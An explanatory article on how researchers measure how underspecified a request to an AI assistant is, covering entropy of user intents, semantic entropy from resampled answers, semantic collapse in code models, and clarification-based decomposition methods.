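# Measuring how underspecified a request to an AI system is

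## What does it mean for a request to be underspecified by some amount?

A request to an AI system is underspecified when it leaves open something that affects which answer the user wants. Someone who types "Summarise this report" into a chat assistant hasn't said who will read the summary or how long it should be, so the assistant has to ask or guess. Most such assistants are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and write replies to users. Some also work as agents, carrying out longer jobs by searching the web, running code or operating other software.

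Researchers have tried to measure how much a request leaves open, mostly for practical reasons. An assistant with a decent estimate could ask a question when a request leaves a lot open and proceed when it leaves little open. Estimates also matter to people who build tests, because a wrong answer to an underspecified question may reflect a bad question rather than a weak model. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) estimate in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* that between 16% and just over half of the questions in four standard question-answering benchmarks are underspecified.

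Measuring how underspecified a request is depends on four terms. The request is the user's words and any files that come with them. The intent is what this particular user wants, including wishes that the request does not state. An interpretation is one complete reading of the request that a reasonable person could have meant. The output space is the set of answers the task allows, which might be class labels, programs or essays. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, connect these terms by treating a task as a list of constraints, some explicit in the request and some implicit. The acceptable outputs are the members of the output space that satisfy both kinds, so a reply that breaks an unstated constraint fails even if it satisfies every stated one.

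The last term is the equivalence rule, which determines when two outputs count as the same answer. Code has an unusually clear one. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) treats two programs as the same if they return the same results on a shared set of test inputs, however differently they are written. Summaries have no comparably clear rule, and two good summaries for the same reader may hardly share a sentence. This is one reason to doubt that a score for code and a score for prose mean the same thing.

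### Four situations that look alike

"What is the capital of Georgia?" has two right answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta, because "Georgia" can mean the country or the US state. A patient who asks which examination to have for pelvic pain has asked a clear question, but the answer depends on a fact the patient hasn't given, whether the pain is acute or chronic. "How should I organize my desk?" has many good answers, and the request is open-ended if the user would be happy with any of them. A request for the prime factors of a thousand-digit number is fully specified, though hard to fulfill.

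The Georgia question and the pelvic pain question are both underspecified on the broad definition, because something unsaid would change the answer the user wants. Some papers define the term more narrowly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for missing facts. It calls a request ambiguous when the assistant can't be sure which problem the user has in mind, and underspecified when the problem is clear but the user has left out something the solution depends on, which is "information about the case, not the user's intent." *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for agents, makes much the same distinction. Linguists tend to treat ambiguity as a kind of underspecification. According to *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024), every ambiguous sentence is also underspecified,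 but a sentence such as "Don't spend too much" can leave something out without having two readings.

The two usages count different requests as underspecified, so their percentages can't be compared directly. "Summarise this report" leaves the user's intent unclear but isn't missing any fact about the case, so under the narrow usage it would count as ambiguous, not underspecified. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle would count it as underspecified, because one of their four types is an undetermined standard or preference, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

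Underspecified requests are hard to distinguish from open-ended ones. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Georgia and desk examples, proposes a logical test that counts a question as ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. By this test, "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true answers. The test suits factual questions but not summaries, because a short summary for experts and a long one for lay readers can both be accurate even though the user wants only one of them.

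Wagner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of underspecification by whether the user cares which outcome they get. Underspecification is indifferent when the user would accept any outcome that fits the request ("use any reasonable color scheme"), and pragmatic when the user has preferences and expects the listener to infer them. The pragmatic category includes users who discover what they want only after seeing a first attempt. This complicates measuring intent, because these users may have no settled intent when they make the request.

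Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle ran an experiment to tell underspecified questions from hard ones. They had one language model rewrite each question their classifier had flagged, specifying it fully without changing the correct answer, and then gave the rewritten questions to a different model. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. If GPT-4o had lacked the knowledge, it should have gained little from a clarification such as which championship the user meant. The rewriting model had seen the correct answers and may have hinted at them, so the gain is an upper bound on the effect of clarification, although the rewritten questions shared few words with those answers.

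The classifier is less reliable. It matched expert labels 77% of the time, and one question it flagged as underspecified asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier's reason was that accounts of the father's death conflict. But the question has only one reading, so it looks like a hard historical question rather than an underspecified one.

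### The summary example in bits

Suppose that, of the users who send "Summarise this report", 40% want a short summary for experts, 30% want a long one for experts, 20% want a short one for lay readers and 10% want a long one for lay readers. These figures are invented, but they are enough to show how an amount of underspecification can be calculated.

The usual tool is entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution. Its unit, the bit, is the uncertainty that one yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. Two equally likely possibilities take one question to settle, four take two, eight take three, and in general *n* equally likely possibilities carry log₂ *n* bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, each one with probability *p* counts as log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rare wishes count for more than common ones. Entropy is the average of these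 values, weighted by how often each case occurs:

H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

| What the user wants | Probability | log₂(1/*p*) | Probability × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-short | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.529 |
| Expert-long | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.521 |
| Lay-short | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.464 |
| Lay-long | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.332 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.85 |

The request is underspecified by 1.85 bits. The figure would be 2 if the four wishes were equally common and 0 if every user wanted the same thing. Entropy is a lower bound on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out what someone wants. The best strategy here is to ask about the most common wish first, then the next most common, which takes 1.9 questions on average.

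Entropy in bits is easy to misread because it grows so slowly. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, gives the example of a habitat with sixteen equally common species, which is twice as diverse as one with eight but has an entropy of 4 bits rather than 3. Converting entropy back into a count, the number of equally common types that would give the same uncertainty, avoids this problem. For requests, this count is the effective number of interpretations, which is two to the power of the entropy. In the summary example it is 2 to the power of 1.85, or about 3.6, which is less than the actual four because some interpretations are more popular than others.

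### What the number depends on

The figure of 1.85 bits depends on whose requests we include, as well as on the words "Summarise this report". If only experts use the assistant, the lay summaries drop out, the remaining shares become 57% and 43%, and the entropy falls to 0.99 bits.

Context also changes the amount. Suppose the user said earlier in the conversation that everything must fit on a phone screen. Only the short versions are still possible, one twice as likely as the other, so 0.92 bits remain. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context together don't determine what the user wants done, so the same words can be underspecified in one conversation but not in another.

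The analyst also has to decide which differences between interpretations count. If no user cares about length, the four interpretations merge into two, at 70% and 30%, and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If the analyst instead splits each of the four equally into a version with bullet points and a version without, the entropy rises to 2.85 bits and the effective number doubles to 7.2. Jost shows that the effective number always doubles when every type splits into two equal halves, whatever the starting proportions. This property is desirable when measuring species diversity, but it lets an analyst inflate a request's score at will by counting distinctions that no user cares about.

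Records of real users give some guide to which distinctions a measure should include. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They compared each first query with the final version the researcher wrote after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final query added information. Of those 176 first queries, 45% omitted the scope of the question, such as a period or a population, 37% omitted a precise technical term, and 33% omitted a preference about the answer. Three people are a small sample, and the team chose conversations in which the user had reformulated the query, so the percentages show what kinds of information users leave out but not how often they do so in general.

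Entropy also doesn't measure stakes. Two equally likely readings amount to one bit whether they differ in the length of a summary or in whether money leaves a bank account. She et al. describe an agent that a user tells to "handle" a payment request and that pays it, although rejecting it or checking with the user would have fitted the instruction equally well. Nor does a number of bits show which part of a request is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with parts left missing or ambiguous, found that the kind of damage depended on the kind of gap. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear, they completed almost as many tasks as before, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Unclear context mostly led agents to use more computation.

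### The request and the model's reaction to it

The 1.85 bits describe a request, a population of users and a context, and calculating them required no language model. Many published measures instead use what a model does when it receives the request, and the two approaches can give different results.

Richter and Papadakis give an example from a programming benchmark, where the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. This could reasonably mean the largest number of any kind or the largest whole number. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program for the largest number of any kind every time they tried it, while the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. This is semantic collapse, in which the request has at least two interpretations but the model's answers follow only one. From the answers alone, it looks the same as a clear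 request that the model has understood. Conversely, Lee and colleagues point out that a model which invents facts can give a wide spread of answers to a question with only one meaning.

*LHAW* makes agents' behaviour part of its definition of underspecification. It classes a task with missing information as "outcome-critical" when agents consistently fail at it, and as divergent or benign otherwise. This is useful to a company deciding when its agent should stop and ask. But a new agent that guessed better would change the class of some tasks even though the requests stayed the same.

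### What a good measure should do

A good measure should rise when someone removes relevant information from a request. In the summary example, "Write a short summary of this report for experts" has an entropy of 0 bits. Without "short", the entropy is 0.99 bits, and without "for experts" as well, it is 1.85 bits. Entropy behaves this way on average, but not in every case. In an office where nearly everyone wants a short summary for experts, the request is fairly clear without those details, and adding "this one is for the newspaper" may make the intended length less certain. A fair test of a measure therefore needs many requests.

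The measure should also ignore variation that makes no difference to the user. "Please give me a summary of this report" should score the same as "Summarise this report". Human labellers, like machines, sometimes mistake such variation for ambiguity. AmbigNQ, a dataset of ambiguous questions, includes "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" because the answers include a peak, a state and a country, all correct at once. Lee and colleagues found 206 questions there with the same fault.

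Finally, the values should be repeatable, so that a second team with new samples or annotators gets roughly the same number. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle kept AmbigNQ out of their main dataset partly because its annotators had such different thresholds for calling a question underspecified. But repeatability is worth little by itself, because a model that always chooses the same interpretation of a request will produce a score of zero every time, even if the request is underspecified.

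Six kinds of measure are in use or on offer:

- Researchers can put the same request to a model many times and measure how much the answers vary.
- They can write out the possible interpretations first and attach probabilities to them, as in the summary example.
- They can reword the request without changing its meaning and record how far the output moves, which is prompt sensitivity.
- They can ask several people to pick the best answer and measure how much they disagree.
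- They can count clarifying turns, each made up of a question from the assistant and the user's reply, on the reasoning of Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, that each good question narrows the range of viable solutions.
- They can strip information out of a full request and measure the quality loss, as Wen and colleagues do by scoring the answers to both versions against what the full request asked for.

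## Do varied answers to the same request show that it was underspecified?

A simple way to estimate how much a request leaves open is to send it to the same model several times and see how much the answers differ. The answers can differ because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each partly at random but favoring likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. At a temperature near zero, the model gives almost the same reply every time, and higher settings produce more variety.

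A researcher who resamples in this way collects some number *k* of answers, usually between 5 and 25, and sorts them into groups that count as the same under the equivalence rule. The sizes of the groups then give a score. Suppose ten answers to "Summarise this report" include six short summaries for experts, three long ones for experts and one short one for lay readers. There are three common ways to score this result:

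- The number of groups is three.
- The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. The formula is the one used for the users' wishes, but the probabilities are now the groups' shares of the answers (60%, 30% and 10%).
- The chance that two answers differ is 60%, because 27 of the 45 possible pairs come from different groups.

Counting groups gives one odd answer as much weight as the most common interpretation. The other two scores avoid this problem. The maximum semantic entropy depends on the number of answers sampled. Ten answers can form at most ten groups, so their semantic entropy can't exceed 3.32 bits.

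Researchers first used semantic entropy to predict when a model's answer is wrong. They assumed, as Ilia and Aziz (2024) describe it in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, that a model whose answers vary in meaning is struggling with the question. Ilia and Aziz divide the entropy by the largest value possible for the number of groups of answers with the same meaning, which helps when comparing prompts for likely errors. The result would not work as a measure of underspecification, because a request whose answers split evenly between two meanings and one whose answers split evenly among eight would both get the maximum score.

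### When two answers count as the same

For code, the researcher groups programs by their outputs on shared test inputs. Testing a finite set of inputs can't prove that two programs are identical, so *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses "pointwise incoherence", the probability that two sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. Two programs whose outputs differ only for empty lists fall into separate groups, but they add little to this score if empty lists are rare.

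Prose answers are usually grouped by entailment in both directions, meaning that two answers share a group if a separate model judges that each implies the other. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which are the same answer to a question about France. This test works for short factual answers. It would probably fail for summaries, because two short expert summaries of one report will often each mention a finding that the other omits, so neither implies the other. Ten such summaries could form ten groups and score 3.32 bits even if they all followed the same interpretation of the request.

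Embeddings avoid the yes-or-no decision. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use embeddings in *INSIDE* to define EigenScore, a measure of how widely a set of answers spreads:

E = (1/*K*) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/*K*) Σᵢ log λᵢ

Here *K* is the number of answers, and the first Σ is a *K*-by-*K* table of how strongly each pair of embeddings varies together. I is the identity matrix, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, which measure the spread in *K* independent directions. If the answers are nearly identical, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to zero, so most of the logarithms are very negative and the score is low. If the answers vary more, more of the eigenvalues are sizeable and the score is higher. The small constant α, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.001, avoids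 taking the logarithm of zero. They used ten answers per question and took the embeddings from a middle layer of the model itself.

Chen and colleagues built EigenScore to detect invented facts, and *Generation Space Size* (2025) adapted it to rank prompts by how many answers they allow. The score isn't measured in bits and doesn't give the number of interpretations. It can also rise because answers differ in details that no user cares about.

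Researchers can disagree about how to group the same prose answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of similarity in models' answers to open-ended requests, used the request "Write a metaphor involving time" as its main example and described the answers as falling into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Their plots, their clustering and a language model's labels for what each answer compared time to all contradicted it. They also found that much of the measured similarity came from the answers responding to the same prompt. Embeddings of summaries should have this problem too, because any ten summaries of one report will resemble each other, even if they are written for different readers.

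### Models that settle on one interpretation

If a model always answers "Summarise this report" with a short summary for experts, its semantic entropy is zero, even though the entropy of the users' wishes is 1.85 bits. This model satisfies the 40% of users who want that kind of summary, whereas a model that varied its summaries in the same proportions as the users' wishes would satisfy only 30% (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Training a model to please as many users as possible therefore favours giving only the most popular kind of answer.

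Richter and Papadakis measured how often models do this when writing code. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Qwen3-32B on three sets of Python tasks. They used MBPP's 378 beginner tasks in three underspecified versions: one ambiguous, one missing a requirement and one with a contradiction added. HumanEval's 164 tasks and 182 contest problems from LiveCodeBench each had one underspecified version. The models answered each task up to 25 times at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers used the original benchmarks' tests to decide which program was the intended one, and the tests' inputs to compare the programs with each other.

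On average, the answers varied more when information was missing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, inconsistency (the pointwise incoherence defined above) was 2.79 times as high as on the original tasks. But for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, the programs from ten answers showed no differences on the tests. The table gives the share of such tasks for ten answers and for 25.

| Underspecified tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
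|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8% → 52.6% | 50.3% → 43.9% | 73.0% → 23.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1% → 59.5% | 56.1% → 48.4% | 50.3% → 43.4% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6% → 61.6% | 57.1% → 50.3% | 57.4% → 50.0% |
| HumanEval | 86.6% → 82.3% | 76.2% → 70.1% | 89.6% → 42.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% → 43.4% | 53.3% → 48.4% | 44.5% → 43.4% |

Many of the incomplete HumanEval tasks were hardly underspecified, because their descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that make up for much of the missing text. Claude's first program was right 87.9% of the time on these tasks, only 5 points less than on the originals. The pass rates that Richter and Papadakis give for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on the incomplete MBPP tasks are identical to the decimal at all four sample sizes, which looks like a copying error. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may collapse more or less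 often.

Collapse is harmless when the model settles on the interpretation the user intended, but Richter and Papadakis count it as harmful when all the programs behave alike and none passes the tests. With ten answers per task, harmful collapse affected as few as about 3% of the original HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of the MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. On the underspecified MBPP tasks, it rose to between 23% and 55%. On the underspecified LiveCodeBench tasks, neither harmful collapse nor the pass rates changed much, so most of the harmful collapse there probably comes from contest problems that the models get wrong in the same way each time.

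The result also depends on the test inputs. Richter and Papadakis compared Claude's programs on 1,000 generated inputs instead of the benchmarks' own inputs. Harmful collapse rose by 3% to 14% on most of the underspecified sets, because the generated inputs exposed fewer differences between the programs, but it fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

"Harmful" here means that the model missed what one person, the benchmark's author, intended. In the task about the maximum of a mixed list, most programmers might prefer Claude's interpretation to the one the benchmark tests for. If nineteen out of twenty did, the entropy of the interpretations they want would be only 0.29 bits, and a score of zero would be nearly right. Richter and Papadakis's experiment shows that agreement among answers is poor evidence that the model has understood the user. But they had no figures on how many users want each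 interpretation, so the experiment can't show how many bits the score is off by.

### When an assistant relies on variation to ask questions

Some coding assistants use variation in their answers to decide whether to ask the user a question. Richter and Papadakis simulated one based on the design of an earlier system, ClarifyGPT. The assistant used GPT-4.1-mini to write several programs for a task, and if the programs fell into more than one group, it asked about the difference. A second language model, which had the intended program, answered as the user. The assistant then updated the task description and tried again until all its programs agreed.

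The questions raised the share of ambiguous MBPP tasks solved from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% of original tasks that GPT-4.1-mini solved. On HumanEval, the share rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, within 1.2 points of the share of original tasks solved. The questions hardly helped on the contradictory MBPP tasks, where the share rose from 11.2% to 13.8%. On 11.0% to 49.7% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, the assistant asked nothing because its first programs all agreed, and its answer was wrong.

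Harmful collapse became more common as the conversations went on, reaching 86.2% on the contradictory tasks. Part of this increase is built into the procedure. A conversation ends only when the programs agree, so by the end every failed task counts as a harmful collapse. But the questions were also weak, because they could only concern differences among the model's own programs. If two wrong programs treat an empty list differently, the assistant asks about empty lists, and the misunderstanding that made both programs wrong never comes up.

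Models also settle on one interpretation when they answer questions in prose. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third lacks a necessary detail, like "When was that building constructed?" They tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When a detail was missing, the models overwhelmingly picked an interpretation and answered instead of asking for it. Some models kept the same interpretation across samples while others switched between several, so the amount of variation depended on the model as well as the question.

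### How many answers would be enough?

Taking more samples catches more interpretations, but slowly. Suppose a model follows some other interpretation in a fraction ε of its answers. One answer misses it with probability 1 − ε, and *k* independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. To say with 95% confidence that ε is below 1%, the researcher needs enough matching answers that such a run would happen at most 5% of the time if ε were 1%:

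0.99ᵏ ≤ 0.05, so *k* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 answers. At the same confidence, ten matching answers show only that other interpretations make up at most 26% of the model's answers, and 25 show that they make up at most 11%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 programs for every MBPP task would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten.

The guarantee covers what the model would write, which may be very different from what users want. If a model never writes for lay readers, all 300 summaries would be for experts, and 30% of the users in the example would still want something else. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because it only reduces the chance of missing an answer that the model sometimes gives.

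Another possible remedy is to sample from several models, which may have different preferences. *Artificial Hivemind* gives some reason to doubt that they do. For each open-ended request, it collected 50 answers from each of 25 models and looked at the 50 most similar. If every model had its own distinct style, these would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism applies here too, since answers to the same request will have a lot in common anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more diverse, so a model's usual answers may understate the range it can produce.

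The model's internal scores may hold some information that its answers don't. *Semantic Energy* (2025) examined questions where all of a model's answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always zero for such questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A measure based on the raw scores behind each token ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gain is modest, and the test was about detecting wrong answers, which need not come from underspecified requests.

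### Other reasons for varied answers

A clear request can also produce varied answers. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small model answered the same multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.92 bits, slightly more than the 1.85 bits for the summary request. But the question had one right answer, B, and the answers varied because of the model's limited ability. Goloburda and colleagues use the illustration "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert", which would get varied answers because it is open-ended.

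Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) try to separate such causes in *Prompting the Unknown* with what they call the prompt-response concept model. They divide the work of answering into stages. The model first forms an understanding of the request, then settles on the content of a response, and then puts that content into words. Each stage can add uncertainty, and the total can't exceed the sum:

H(*Y*|*X*) ≤ H(*Zₓ*|*X*) + H(*Z_y*|*Zₓ*) + H(*Y*|*Z_y*)

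*X* is the request, *Zₓ* the model's understanding of it, *Z_y* the planned content and *Y* the finished answer. Each H is the entropy that remains in one quantity once the other is known. The first term grows when the request leaves things out. "Summarise this report" doesn't specify the reader, so the model may assume an expert one time and a lay reader the next. The second term reflects the quality of the model, because a weak model may plan different content from the same understanding. The last term combines variability in the task itself, as when someone asks for the result of a coin toss, with redundancy, meaning different words for the same content. Grouping equivalent answers is supposed to remove the redundancy, but it leaves the other sources of variation in the score.

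Zhang and colleagues removed growing shares of the text from 100 multiple-choice medical questions, by sentence, detail or token, and collected 100 answers to each version. As they removed more text, accuracy fell and the entropy of the answers rose for every model, although the rise was less steady for smaller models. More accurate models also had lower entropy. Gemma 2 27B did better with the full text than GPT-4o-mini did with up to 80% of it. Missing information and a weaker model therefore have similar effects, so a single entropy score can't show which is responsible.

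The inequality doesn't solve this problem. It gives an upper limit, so a researcher can't subtract two of the terms from the measured total to find the third. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first term also includes some effects of an imperfect model.

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the spread of a model's answers can tell a well-informed model from an ignorant one. Suppose a model spreads its answers over *K* possibilities. If the true answers have exactly the same spread, the model is perfectly informed. If the only right answer is the one the model gives least often, the model gives it at most 1/*K* of the time, so its error, measured as the extra surprise from believing the wrong distribution, is at least log₂ *K* bits. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them must be the same too. Tomov and colleagues had in mind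 questions that stay ambiguous whatever the user adds, such as which drug to take for type 2 diabetes when several are plausible. But the proof depends only on the two distributions, so it also holds if the true distribution describes what users want.

Difficulty can even reverse which of two task sets looks more underspecified. In Richter and Papadakis's results for Claude with ten programs per task, the missing information lowered the share of tasks with at least one correct program by 33.4 points on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, but by only 3.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Yet the programs disagreed more on LiveCodeBench (22.2% inconsistency) than on MBPP (15.8%). Someone going by variation alone would conclude that LiveCodeBench's contest problems were the more underspecified set.

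Temperature also affects the result, even when the request stays the same. When Richter and Papadakis raised GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, harmful collapse on the original MBPP tasks fell from 15.1% to 10.3%.

Ilia and Aziz propose measuring the share of sampled answers that a judge finds adequate, instead of how much the answers vary. For the question "What is a date?", this separates a model that gives several sensible answers from one that gives several nonsensical ones, which semantic entropy can't do. It also predicted errors better in their experiments. But this share doesn't measure underspecification, because a request with four interpretations and a request with one can both get a perfect score.

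### Variation as a one-sided warning

Richter and Papadakis call inconsistency between answers a meaningful signal, but they don't treat consistency as evidence that the request was clear.

For code, Valentin and colleagues show mathematically that the rate at which programs disagree sets a minimum on their error rate. If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. So if each program is wrong with probability *e*, they disagree with probability at most 2*e*. Programs that disagree 30% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 15% of the time. Valentin and colleagues tested this with 16 models and ten programs per task. Disagreement occurred on 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors and 66% of those on HumanEval, and never on tasks without errors.

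Treating disagreement between answers as a sign of error assumes that each task has one correct program. If the user has a definite intent, the program that fits it counts as the correct one, and disagreement proves that some of the answers are not what the user wanted. It doesn't show whether the request or the model is the cause. For open-ended requests, disagreement doesn't prove that any answer is wrong, since two different answers can both be right.

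Variation works less well as a warning of underspecification in particular. With ten answers, it would have flagged only 27% to 50% of the underspecified MBPP tasks. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this more directly in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and measured how often an ambiguous question scored higher than an unambiguous one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With semantic entropy as the score, the rate was 54% on AmbigQA, 56% on TriviaQA and 50% on a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. Counting the groups instead gave rates between 54% and 59%.

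Bad labels may explain part of this. AmbigQA, also known as AmbigNQ, contains the mislabelled questions that Lee and colleagues found, and a language model supplied the TriviaQA labels. But a classifier that used the model's internal activity reached 73% on AmbigQA, so the labels contain a pattern that semantic entropy mostly misses.

A false alarm matters because each cause of variation calls for a different response. Goloburda and colleagues suggest looking the answer up when the model lacks knowledge, giving one or more valid answers when there are several, and asking the user when the request is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which could mean all 256 levels or the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. For this question, an error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer. An assistant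 relying on this figure might search for better facts when it only needed to ask which count the user meant.

The code and question-answering results probably differ because the experiments made different comparisons. Richter and Papadakis compared underspecified tasks with complete versions of the same tasks, and Zhang and colleagues compared medical questions with shortened versions. In both experiments, the subject stayed about as difficult when information was removed, but the answers usually varied more. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared questions on different subjects, where the model's knowledge varies a great deal. An assistant has only one version of a new request, so it can't compare how much its answers vary with how much they would vary if the request were complete.

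## What is gained by writing out the possible interpretations first?

Repeated answers to a request can differ because the request has several interpretations, or because the model is unsure how to answer any one of them. Writing out the interpretations first makes it possible to separate these causes. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced a way of doing this in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. One language model writes several clarified versions of the request. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version might add that the country is the United States. A model then answers each version several times, and the researcher pools all the answers, groups them by meaning and splits the entropy of the pool into two parts:

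H(*Y*|*X*) = I(*Y*; *C*|*X*) + E[H(*Y*|*X*, *C*)]

*X* is the request, *C* the clarification and *Y* the answer. The left side is the total entropy of the pooled answers. The last term is the average entropy of the answers to each clarified version, weighted by the version's probability, so it measures the variation within versions. The middle term is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the clarification reduces uncertainty about the answer, in bits. It measures the variation between versions, and Hou and colleagues use it as their estimate of ambiguity.

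In the summary example, the clarified versions are the four kinds of summary that users want, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The split then depends on what the model does with them:

| What the model writes | Total bits | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different fixed summary for each version | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0 |
| The same, but with bullet points half the time | 2.85 | 1.85 | 1 |
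| A fixed summary for each kind of reader, ignoring length | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| A different fixed summary for each version, with all versions wrongly weighted as equal | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The bullet points show the advantage over semantic entropy, which would rise to 2.85 bits because of a detail that no clarification mentions, while the between-part stays at 1.85 bits. But if the model ignores length, the between-part falls to 0.88 bits even though users still care about it. The mutual information measures how much the interpretations change this model's answers, so requests look clearer than they are when the model follows instructions badly.

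Hou and colleagues treat the entropy within versions as a rough estimate of gaps in the model's knowledge. In one of their examples, a clear question about a royal proclamation produced high uncertainty, and most of the entropy was within versions. For "What is the lowest # on the FM dial", which doesn't name a country, most of it was between versions. But open-ended requests also add to the entropy within versions, because a model asked for any desert animal can give many good answers without lacking knowledge.

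### How well the split detects ambiguity

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, with GPT-4 writing the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answering. The between-part ranked an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy. On a set of instructions they built with more obvious ambiguities, the figures were 81.3% and 66.0%. When they clarified the clarified versions a second time, the between-part dropped sharply, as it should when a request becomes more informative.

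The setup of the AmbigQA comparison favored Hou and colleagues' method. It used GPT-4, the stronger model, which was given 16 similar questions as examples before writing each set of clarifications, while semantic entropy relied on GPT-3.5's answers alone. When Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) reran both methods with GPT-4 throughout for *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, the gap shrank to 3.5 points (60.7% against 57.2%). With three newer models giving the answers, Hou and colleagues' method scored between 61.7% and 64.6%. Lee, Yoon and Lee were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully, but the original 17-point advantage still looks too large.

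Clear questions also score above zero, with an average between-part of 0.28 in the original test, against 0.67 for ambiguous questions. Some of that 0.28 could arise because small sets of answers differ by chance. If a model guesses at random among five answers, and each of four clarified versions gets ten guesses, the between-part will average about 0.26 bits even though the clarifications make no difference.

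Grouping the answers is as hard here as it is for plain resampling. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the split but replaces the groups with a graded measure of similarity between answers, which should suit prose better than a yes-or-no rule. Database queries allow a more direct check. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the two-stage idea to questions about clinical data. A system writes several interpretations, generates several queries for each and runs them all to distinguish disagreement between interpretations from unstable query-writing.

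### Simulating the user's reply

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) elicit interpretations indirectly by having the model write one clarifying question, then answer it ten times as the user. They group the replies by meaning and compute the entropy across the groups. For a request about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the model wrote a question about whether the user meant awards or nominations. The simulated user meant awards in 80% of the replies, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

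A single question can miss part of what a request leaves unspecified. If the model is given "Summarise this report" and asks only about the reader, the score can reach 0.88 bits, but that score does not account for uncertainty about the summary's length.

Zhang and Choi tested whether the score could identify answers that clarification would improve. This is harder than detecting ambiguity, because the model must also answer correctly once the question is clear. The tests covered question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence implies another, with GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models. The score ranked a case that clarification would help above one that it wouldn't between 50% and 63% of the time. It beat the other methods in four of six settings, but its best result, 62.8%, was almost the same as the 62.5% for the entropy of plain answers.

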